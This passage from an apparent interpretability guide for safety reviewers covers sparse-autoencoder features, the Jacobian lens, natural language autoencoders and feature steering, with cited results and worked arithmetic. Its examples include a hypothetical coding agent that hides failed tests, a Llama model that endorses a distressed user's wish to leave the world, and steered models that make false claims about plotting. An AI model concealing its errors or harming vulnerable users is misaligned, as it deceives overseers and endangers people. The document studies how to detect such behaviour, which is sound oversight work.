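An accurate label can still mislead a reviewer about a concept, because an SAE may use several features to represent it. Larger SAEs often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their smallest SAE had one base64 feature, while a larger one had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A reviewer who finds a feature for lies in fiction may miss separate features for lies in negotiations and lies to customers.

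Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here a general feature stays inactive on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature has taken them over. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model uses two perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{a}$ for deception and $\mathbf{b}$ for insurance fraud, and that insurance fraud always involves deception. A passage about it then produces the vector $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. But it could instead tilt the insurance-fraud feature to

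$$\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This single feature rebuilds the vector exactly at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the tilted feature, and the deception feature is inactive on insurance fraud even though the model represents deception there. *A is for Absorption* (2024) documented this problem in real SAEs using features for a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to respond to words starting with S was inactive on "short", which had its own feature.

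The deception feature's page doesn't show the gap, because it lists only passages on which the feature is active. A reviewer can find the gap by testing new sentences or by searching for features with similar directions. In the example, the tilted feature has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the deception feature. A search that compared labels would miss the tilted feature, whose label mentions only insurance.

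The model may also represent something that no feature captures, which ends up in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A reviewer can test whether this error matters by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the model again. If the suspicious behaviour disappears, its cause may lie in the error, which no feature page shows. But the replacement also makes the model slightly worse at everything, so the reviewer should check that it still answers ordinary questions properly. If the behaviour persists, the features carry enough information to produce it, so it makes sense to search them.

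### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Good labels are also weaker evidence about the model than they appear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Under automatic labelling, the resulting features scored about as interpretable as those from trained models, across a range of model sizes and layers.

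Even a random network gives each word its own vector and passes that vector from layer to layer, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word or a group of words that occur together. The label will be accurate, but it describes a pattern in the text, not anything the network learned. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a feature that responds to a single word. The vase and French sentences in the table help with this check, because an SAE trained on a random network is less likely to find a feature that is active on the same idea in different words.

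### The Jacobian lens

Two newer tools turn an activation vector into words without any features or labels. One of them, the Jacobian lens, improves on the older logit lens, which converts the residual stream from a middle layer directly into logits, as if it came from the last layer. This assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end. The assumption holds near the output but often fails in earlier layers, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

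Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, correct for what the later layers do. They measure how a tiny change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, changes the final layer at that token and every later one. These effects form a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 passages of text to get one matrix per layer:

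$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final steps, where $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A made-up example shows how this differs from the logit lens. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a score for "web" followed by a score for "spider". A middle layer holds (2, 1), so the logit lens ranks "web" first. If the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens makes the same swap, gets (1, 2), and ranks "spider" first.

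This example is based on a real case, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. To check that the model was using this word, the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activation alone. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first, rather than that the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8".

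These tests are good evidence that a concept in the lens can matter to the answer, but much weaker evidence about concepts that don't appear. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked for the count. They conclude that well-practised tasks can bypass the part of the model that the lens reads, and warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might do the same.

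The lens also has one entry per token, so a word that the model splits into pieces appears in fragments. On a transcript about blackmail, the lens showed only "black". A variant showed "blackmail" by building a direction for each whole word from passages where that word would come next, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. The readouts are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they show the next token.

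Outside tests of the Jacobian lens have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. A replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, failed. The experimenters compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's next token. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the exception was nearly a tie, with ranks of 220 and 221. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose.

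The GPT-2 result doesn't overturn the tests on Claude and Qwen. The experimenters didn't test whether the lens finds unspoken steps such as "spider", and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. They also used at most 150 passages, though Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. But the result is a good reason to run the logit lens as well before trusting the lens on a small model.

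One of the GPT-2 experiments also produced a false success. After the experimenters deleted all but the largest 1% of the numbers in the matrix, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top answers across 60 prompts were the same nine tokens, all fillers such as commas. A reviewer who sees the same few words at every position is probably looking at a similar fault.

Researchers are still changing the method. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the average Jacobian to the best linear prediction of the model's upcoming output, and describes how nonlinear behaviour makes the two differ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to reduce that problem by sorting each layer's activations into eight groups and computing a separate Jacobian for each group.

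### Natural language autoencoders

The lens gives a list of words, whereas a natural language autoencoder gives several short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small average error:

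$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $AR(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The idea is that if the activation can be recovered from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

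The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. If the two copies start without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guess what a model would be attending to at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

They then looked for signs that the descriptions were faithful. The two copies might have been using a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so it depended mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would follow. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that should have ended in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in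 the description to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. The rhyme's ending changed to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, among the Opus 4.6 version's claims that can be checked against the text, 64% of those about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, and confirming anything important by another method. The accuracy figures do not cover claims about what the model is thinking, which cannot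 be checked against the text.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports the most worrying test, which compared two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the normal way and one starting from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The second scored almost as high as the first (0.68 against 0.70), although 99.3% of its claims were false. Even in the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training.

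This is probably because a little accurate information can raise the score a lot. Most descriptions end by quoting the last token correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on that final paragraph scored 0.67. The researchers used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training data, and their descriptions were much less accurate than those for Opus 4.6. But the test still shows that a good reconstruction score is not evidence that a description is true.

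Natural language autoencoders can also help write and check the labels on feature pages. Lin and Chanin gave the verbalizer a feature's direction instead of an activation, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable label without seeing any example passages. They also scored existing labels by comparing them with the verbalizer's description, which worked "okay". When they instead ran the label through the reconstructor and compared the result with the feature's direction, the score was almost always very bad, even for sensible labels. They don't know why the method works when it does, so for now it is best used alongside other checks.

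The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In May 2026, Neuronpedia offered the tool for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour and 16 tokens per request, or 1,920 tokens an hour. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer at each token, so a reviewer can run it over a whole transcript and use the autoencoder only where something unexpected appears.

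## Changing a feature's strength and reading the result

A feature's page and a few test sentences can show when the feature is active. To find out what the feature does, a reviewer has to change its strength and compare the model's replies. Changing the strength takes only simple arithmetic, but the replies are harder to interpret because the change can also impair the model.

### Adding, suppressing, clamping and capping

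The basic operation adds a vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at one token, $\mathbf{w}$ is the feature's direction, and $c$ is the steering strength. Dividing $\mathbf{w}$ by its length gives it a length of 1, so $c$ is the length of the added vector. The software usually adds this vector at every token of the prompt and the reply.

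Suppressing a feature with a negative $c$ is different from removing it. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the feature's direction at one token and none at the next. Setting $c = -5$ reduces the feature's value to 0 at the first token, as intended, but to −5 at the second, a value the model may never produce on its own.

Clamping avoids this by setting the feature to a chosen strength $\alpha$ at every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps. The software computes the SAE's reconstruction and keeps the reconstruction error. It then changes the one feature to $\alpha$, rebuilds the vector and adds the error back, which preserves whatever the SAE cannot represent. Since only one feature changes, the other terms cancel and leave

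$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\alpha - f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's original strength. With $\alpha = 10$, a token where the feature had strength 3 receives 7 more units, and a token where it was inactive receives 10. With $\alpha = 0$, clamping removes what the SAE detected and leaves every other token alone.

Clamping a feature to a high value produces the most striking demonstrations. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recall one in which Claude 3 Sonnet was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. It normally answered "Walk", but it answered "Walk across the bridge" when a feature for transit infrastructure was clamped to five times its highest recorded value.

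Capping changes an activation only when it crosses a limit. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use this rule:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min\big(\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

The term $\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$ measures how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}$ the activation contains, and $\tau$ is the lowest amount allowed. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, an activation containing 3 units of $\mathbf{v}$ gains 2 more, and one containing 8 stays as it is.

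### The Assistant Axis as a case of capping

The Assistant Axis page on Neuronpedia lets a visitor see the effects of capping. The axis is not an SAE feature. To compute it, Lu and colleagues had each model answer 240 questions normally and again while playing 275 characters, such as a ghost or a jester. They averaged the activations for the normal answers and subtracted the average for the answers that were fully in character. A low value along this axis means the model has moved away from its usual assistant character.

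They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded, which is close to the model's normal average. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. Prompts that told the models to play a harmful character then produced nearly 60% fewer harmful replies, and scores on four tests of general ability did not fall. However, the team chose the layers and the cap by comparing many settings on these kinds of test, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

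In one conversation with Llama, a simulated user in distress became increasingly isolated, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap on, the model recognised the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Visitors to the Neuronpedia page can enter their own conversations. Chanin and colleagues, who announced the page, invited users to attack the capped model and noted that it was "not unbreakable".

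### Setting the scale

A strength of 100 means little until the reviewer knows how long the model's own activation vectors are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual stream in three small chat models, at the layers where they steered:

| Model | Average length | Strengths tested | Largest strength as a share of the average | A strength of 100 as a share of the average |
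|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | −1,000 to +1,000 | 63% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | −400 to +400 | 52% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | −10 to +10 | 29% | 286% |

A slider setting of 100 would steer Qwen mildly, but in Llama it would add a vector almost three times as long as the activation. This may be why Ramp Labs found, when building Steer, that its Qwen settings were far too strong for Gemma. The simplest fix is to express every strength as a percentage of the typical activation length at the steered layer.

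The average can still be misleading. Qwen's average of 1,577 covers all the prompt's tokens, including the chat-format markers, but the tokens the model writes average only about 840. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 to one of length 1,577 makes it 1.18 times as long, because √(1,577² + 1,000²) is about 1,867. Adding it to one of length 840 makes it 1.55 times as long, which is close to the measured 1.57. The reviewer should therefore look at the vector lengths of individual tokens as well as the overall average.

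Other tools scale settings to the feature's own range, so a setting of 2 means twice its highest recorded strength. This makes it easy to see when a setting exceeds anything in the sample. The natural range also varies between layers. In Qwen, the top-ranked feature's activity rose from 2.0 at layer 12 to 29.1 at layer 24, so a clamp of 10 would be five times the first value and about a third of the second.

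A limit set on one kind of text, such as English, may also fail on another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the Assistant Axis, a direction in activation space, for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The model's ordinary replies fell below the English limit in all 30 other languages, so applying that limit would alter normal behaviour in each of them. The direction also changed, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili.

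### One slider position is one cell of a grid

The usual way to check a feature's label is to steer the feature at one strength and see whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this tests only one cell of a larger grid. The columns are steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the rows are what a reviewer can steer, either the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction.

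To find features worth testing, they gave each model 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical requests, such as recipes. They then ranked the features that were most active on the introspective replies. One feature in Qwen got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples often opened by denying personal thoughts or emotions. They steered it on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 replies per question at each strength:

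| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Replies flagged by a repetition detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Word variety, as a share of the unsteered level | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Replies with no sign of recycled phrasing | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer, when it should have produced more of them if the feature simply produced disclaimers. The model also adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Asked whether it was sentient, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The disclaimers vanished at −1,000, so a reviewer who tried only that setting would have accepted the label.

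Two things weaken this result. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of recycled phrasing, so the new voice was mostly repetitive. The label may also have been poor from the start. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's four top examples to two fresh copies of a language model, neither suggested "AI self-disclaimer". Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, which fits the philosophical voice at +500 well. For this feature, the sweep may have revealed a bad label more than a hidden second behaviour.

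In a cleaner case from Gemma, one feature had a label about AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At a strength of −200, the share of introspective replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. Unexpectedly, the model also began to speak as "we", which it did in 5.6% of the unsteered replies and all 36 of the steered ones. Word variety stayed at 98% of its normal level, and the repetition detector flagged nothing. The 61.1% of steered replies that still contained a disclaimer therefore also used "we".

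Two other Qwen features show why the whole sweep matters. As the strength of a feature about humans creating art increased from −1,000 to +500, the share of replies using philosophical vocabulary rose almost steadily from 0% to 98.6%. With a feature about metaphysical questions, the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1,000, but 88.9% of the replies at +1,000 were loops or nonsense, so the drop is not evidence of another change of behaviour.

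### Several features at once, and random directions

A feature can matter even when suppressing it alone has no visible effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at once produced text laid out like a recipe, with made-up codes in place of the content. One reply was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Their explanation is that the model can rely on the other two features when one is missing.

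But three pushes also add up to a bigger push. The three directions have cosine similarities of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum has length

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At a strength of −500 each, the combined vector is therefore about 955 long. The fair comparison is with a single push of about that size along a random direction, called a matched random control. To make one, the reviewer draws a random vector, scales it to length 1, and picks the strength at which it changes the length and direction of the residual stream as much as the feature does.

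Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered along 50 random directions at −1,000 and collected eight replies to each of six prompts for each direction, or 2,400 replies. Random steering made the activation vectors 1.58 times as long, compared with 1.50 for steering the three features together, and the cosine similarity to the original activation was 0.64 in both cases. A search for code-like filler flagged 6 of the 2,400 replies from random steering (0.25%) and 7 of the 72 from steering the three features together (9.7%). The researchers read the six and found that three had been flagged for ordinary phrases in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

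None of the 360 replies contained the filler when the suppressed features were instead one of five other sets of three, which were active on practical requests and had no special link to introspection. Suppressing just any three features was therefore not enough to cause it.

The random directions also did considerable damage. They cut word variety to 65% of normal, and the repetition detector flagged 8.5% of their replies, compared with 4.2% for the three features. The random directions and the three features differed in the kind of damage they did. The filler search looks for codes like those the joint suppression produced, so it could miss equally serious damage that takes another form. The seven flagged replies also came from only three prompts, four of them from the recipe.

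The other two models partly confirm the result. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of the replies to practical requests, while random directions of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama, suppressing three features together broke 20.8%, while suppressing a single feature at the same slider setting broke none. Suppressing the single feature with a push as large as the three-feature push broke 12.5%, and with only 24 replies in each group, that rate and the 20.8% are too close to tell apart. Some of the apparent advantage of combining features in Llama therefore came from the larger push.

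### Telling a changed model from a broken one

The repetition detector in these experiments flags a reply that is under 20 characters long, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. Damaged text can easily pass all three checks. For example, the invented reply "Ponder the nature of thought. Ponder the nature of mind. Ponder the nature of self." passes, although its 15 words include only 7 different ones.

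The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total, here 7/15, or about 0.47. It is the measure of word variety in the table above, and it showed damage that the detector missed. When the researchers amplified the three Qwen features together on practical requests, the detector flagged none of the replies, although word variety was only 35% of normal. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so steered and unsteered replies should answer the same prompts and have similar lengths.

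Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this check tends to rank outputs the wrong way round, because recycled phrases are easy to predict and score well, whereas a real change of voice is surprising and scores badly. At +500, the disclaimer feature's replies were 6.8 times as surprising as the unsteered replies. Replies from a feature that produced strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings" were only 1.3 times as surprising.

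That misleading score spoiled their attempt to measure how common behaviour changes are. Before generating any text, they set a rule for detecting such a change. The feature's typical vocabulary had to become at least 30 percentage points rarer, fewer than 10% of replies could trigger the repetition detector, and the text had to be less than twice as surprising as normal. They applied the rule to 12,000 replies across the top 50 Qwen features. It flagged only the feature that produced the comma-separated strings, and they rejected that feature after reading the samples.

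They then tried a more general search for shifts in vocabulary and had language models judge the ten largest. The judges dismissed all ten as broken text.

This null result doesn't show that such changes are rare, because the rule could not have detected even the disclaimer feature, whose typical vocabulary became more common at +500. Qwen also tends to repeat phrases at the strengths that change its voice, which leaves few coherent changes to find. The researchers don't estimate how often labels are incomplete, and their evidence wouldn't support an estimate. Their one clean example, in Gemma, does show that a sweep across strengths can reveal something that a single slider position would miss.

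### A procedure for a steering test

The findings above suggest the following routine for a single feature:

1. **Sweep both signs.** Measure the typical length of the activations at the steered layer and try strengths of, say, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of it in each direction, plus zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to predict which sign would show the joint damage and were right for one model out of three.
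2. **Generate enough replies.** If a behaviour appears in none of 12 replies, its true rate could still be as high as 24%, using a 95% interval. With none in 96 replies, the limit is about 4%.
3. **Measure coherence at every strength.** Compare word variety with unsteered replies to the same prompts, and count replies that repeat a five-word phrase.
4. **Include unrelated prompts.** If suppressing a deception feature also ruins recipes, the model is probably damaged in general.
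5. **Add matched random controls.** Use several directions, because any one of them might happen to lie close to something important.
6. **Read the samples.** Ideally, the reader should not know which strength produced each one.

Suppose a coding agent hides a failed test in 40 of 100 trial runs, and a reviewer suppresses a feature labeled "concealing a mistake". The number of concealed failures falls to 12, word variety stays at 97% of normal, and the agent still completes unrelated tasks. If changes of the same size in random directions leave the number at about 38, this is good evidence that the feature contributes to the concealment. If they lower it to 15, almost any change of that size has about the same effect, and the feature's label explains very little of the drop.

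A sweep needs a script, because clicking through a web page would take too long. A laptop is enough, at least for small models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran everything on one with 48 GB of memory, and a sweep of about 600 replies took half an hour.

### How feature steering compares with simpler methods

Steering a feature is a poor way to make a model talk about something. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

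$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

A zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency makes the overall score zero. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

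Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. A LoRA adapter, a compact set of weight changes learned from examples, scored 0.615. Steering with the difference between average activations, which Ramp Labs' Steer uses, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. For every steering method, increasing the strength also made the model worse at following the instruction. The next section describes how to scale LoRA adapters.

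Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by writing new labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each tag to the features that were active on posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 matches per site and setting. With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA score on several sites but remained below prompting.

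The reply shows that well-chosen features with good labels can steer much better than the average feature on Neuronpedia. It does not show that SAE steering matches LoRA in general, because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts and the new tags were easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen say they departed from AxBench by choosing a separate strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues describe doing that too, so better features and simpler labels probably explain most of the gain. Steering with a random sample of Neuronpedia's own labels worked about as badly as before.

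Steering's weaker performance than prompting matters less for a safety review than for a product, because a reviewer steers a feature to learn whether its direction affects a behaviour, which a prompt cannot show. The low score for ordinary labels is a bigger concern. If steering a feature labelled "deception" has no effect, the label may be wrong, so the reviewer cannot conclude that the model lacks a direction for deception.

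Results also vary considerably between setups. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Llama 3.1 with openly available SAEs. They reproduced basic steering, but found that it depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. They also note that steering failures undermine both confirming what features mean and controlling models, since researchers use steering for both.

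Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had more success with the same model, using an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the chat version. At a strength of +10, their feature for describing AI capabilities put related vocabulary in 50% to 80% of replies to practical requests. Word variety was slightly above normal, and 83% of the replies showed no repeated phrasing. The SAE may explain part of the difference, but the teams also steered different features and judged success differently.

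### Side effects on general ability

Steering can look successful on the target behaviour while making the model worse at everything else. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They listed the features that were active when it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested which ones raised refusals on a sample of 250 other prompts. They clamped the best one to 10 and to 12, and also tried a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to consider safety:

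| Phi-3 Mini | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe requests | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Refuses safe requests | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Gives in to attacks spread over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

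At the higher setting, the model refused almost every unsafe request and more than two thirds of the safe ones. Its mathematics score fell by more than half. On the knowledge test, where random guessing scores 25%, it scored 36%. It refused none of the test questions, so refusals do not explain the drop. The system prompt was less effective on single unsafe requests, but it did better against the longer attacks and left the test scores almost unchanged.

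Capping the Assistant Axis avoided this damage, probably because it changes an activation only when it falls below the limit. A clamp acts on every token, including those unrelated to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal may be closely tied to the model's general abilities. Running the same tests with a matched random control would help to separate that explanation from the simpler one, that any push this large causes the damage.

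Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage". In one of their samples, a model steered towards medals had to calculate the tip on a $47.50 bill and began multiplying silver medals by gold ones. A reviewer could mistake a damaged model for a safer one. If suppressing a feature stops a model from writing malware, the reviewer can use a coding test to check whether it can still program.

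### What a steered reply shows about the unsteered model

As with Golden Gate Claude, misbehaviour when a feature is amplified is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the feature may never become that strong without steering. In Qwen, the philosophy feature's average strength was about 12 units higher on introspective replies than on practical ones. If the SAE's directions have a length of about 1, as they do in many SAEs, a steering strength of 500 is roughly 40 times that difference. Some tokens will exceed the average, but the gap is still large.

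Steering can also produce claims that are not evidence of the model's hidden views. Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant character, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. A steered model's claim to be plotting against its developers is no better evidence of a plot, since steering may only have brought out a character that makes such claims.

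Capabilities are a partial exception. If a steered model gives a correct, detailed answer that it normally refuses to give, the knowledge must already be in its weights, because adding a single direction cannot supply that much accurate detail. The reviewer still needs to check that the answer is right, since steered models often produce false statements.

Suppressing the feature in cases where the unsteered model misbehaves gives more direct evidence about normal behaviour, as long as the model otherwise works as before. Clamping works well here because it can set the feature to the value it has in harmless replies. Suppose a feature averages 8 in replies that hide an error and 2 in honest ones. Clamping it to 2 in the first group is a much smaller change than subtracting 500 everywhere. If the behaviour doesn't change, the feature may still be involved, because other features can make up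 for its suppression, as the three Qwen features seemed to do for one another.

The most convincing evidence combines steering with measurements of the unsteered model. For the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had the unsteered model play different characters in 2,750 conversation openings, measured its position on the axis, and followed each opening with harmful questions. The further the model had moved from its assistant character, the more often it gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Capping the same axis reduced harmful answers in separate tests. Together, these results show that the model reaches these states without steering and that changing them affects its behavior. The correlation is only moderate because the character matters as well as the distance. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

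## Changing the weights themselves

Unlike steering, further training changes the weights. A reviewer who has the model from both before and after that training can experiment with the change directly, for example by exaggerating it or keeping only its largest part. The arithmetic is no harder than for steering. But changing the weights can alter what a feature responds to, so the feature's old label may no longer be accurate.

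### A unit with two inputs

The smallest case is a single unit with two inputs that are each either 0 or 1:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 1)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when a text mentions money and $x_2$ is 1 when it mentions hiding something. If both weights are 1, the unit is active only on texts that mention both, and a sensible label would be "hidden payments". The table shows what happens when someone raises $w_1$ to 2, and when someone instead steers the unit by adding 1 to its output:

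| The text mentions | Both weights 1 | $w_1$ raised to 2 | Both weights 1, steered by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hiding only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Money only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With $w_1$ at 2, the unit is active on every text that mentions money, so the label is false. Steering also activates the unit on texts that don't fit the label, but it adds the same amount to every output. The output for hidden payments stays exactly 1 above the output for any other text, so the unit still distinguishes them.

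The label holds for any $w_1$ from just above 0 up to 1 and fails for every value above 1. A reviewer who moved $w_1$ from 0.2 to 0.9 would see only a stronger response, with no warning that a further step to 1.1 changes what the unit detects.

Something similar happens in a large model, where each layer multiplies activation vectors by weight matrices. If training adds a difference $D$ to a matrix $W$, an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ now gives

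$$(W + D)\,\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{h} + D\mathbf{h}$$

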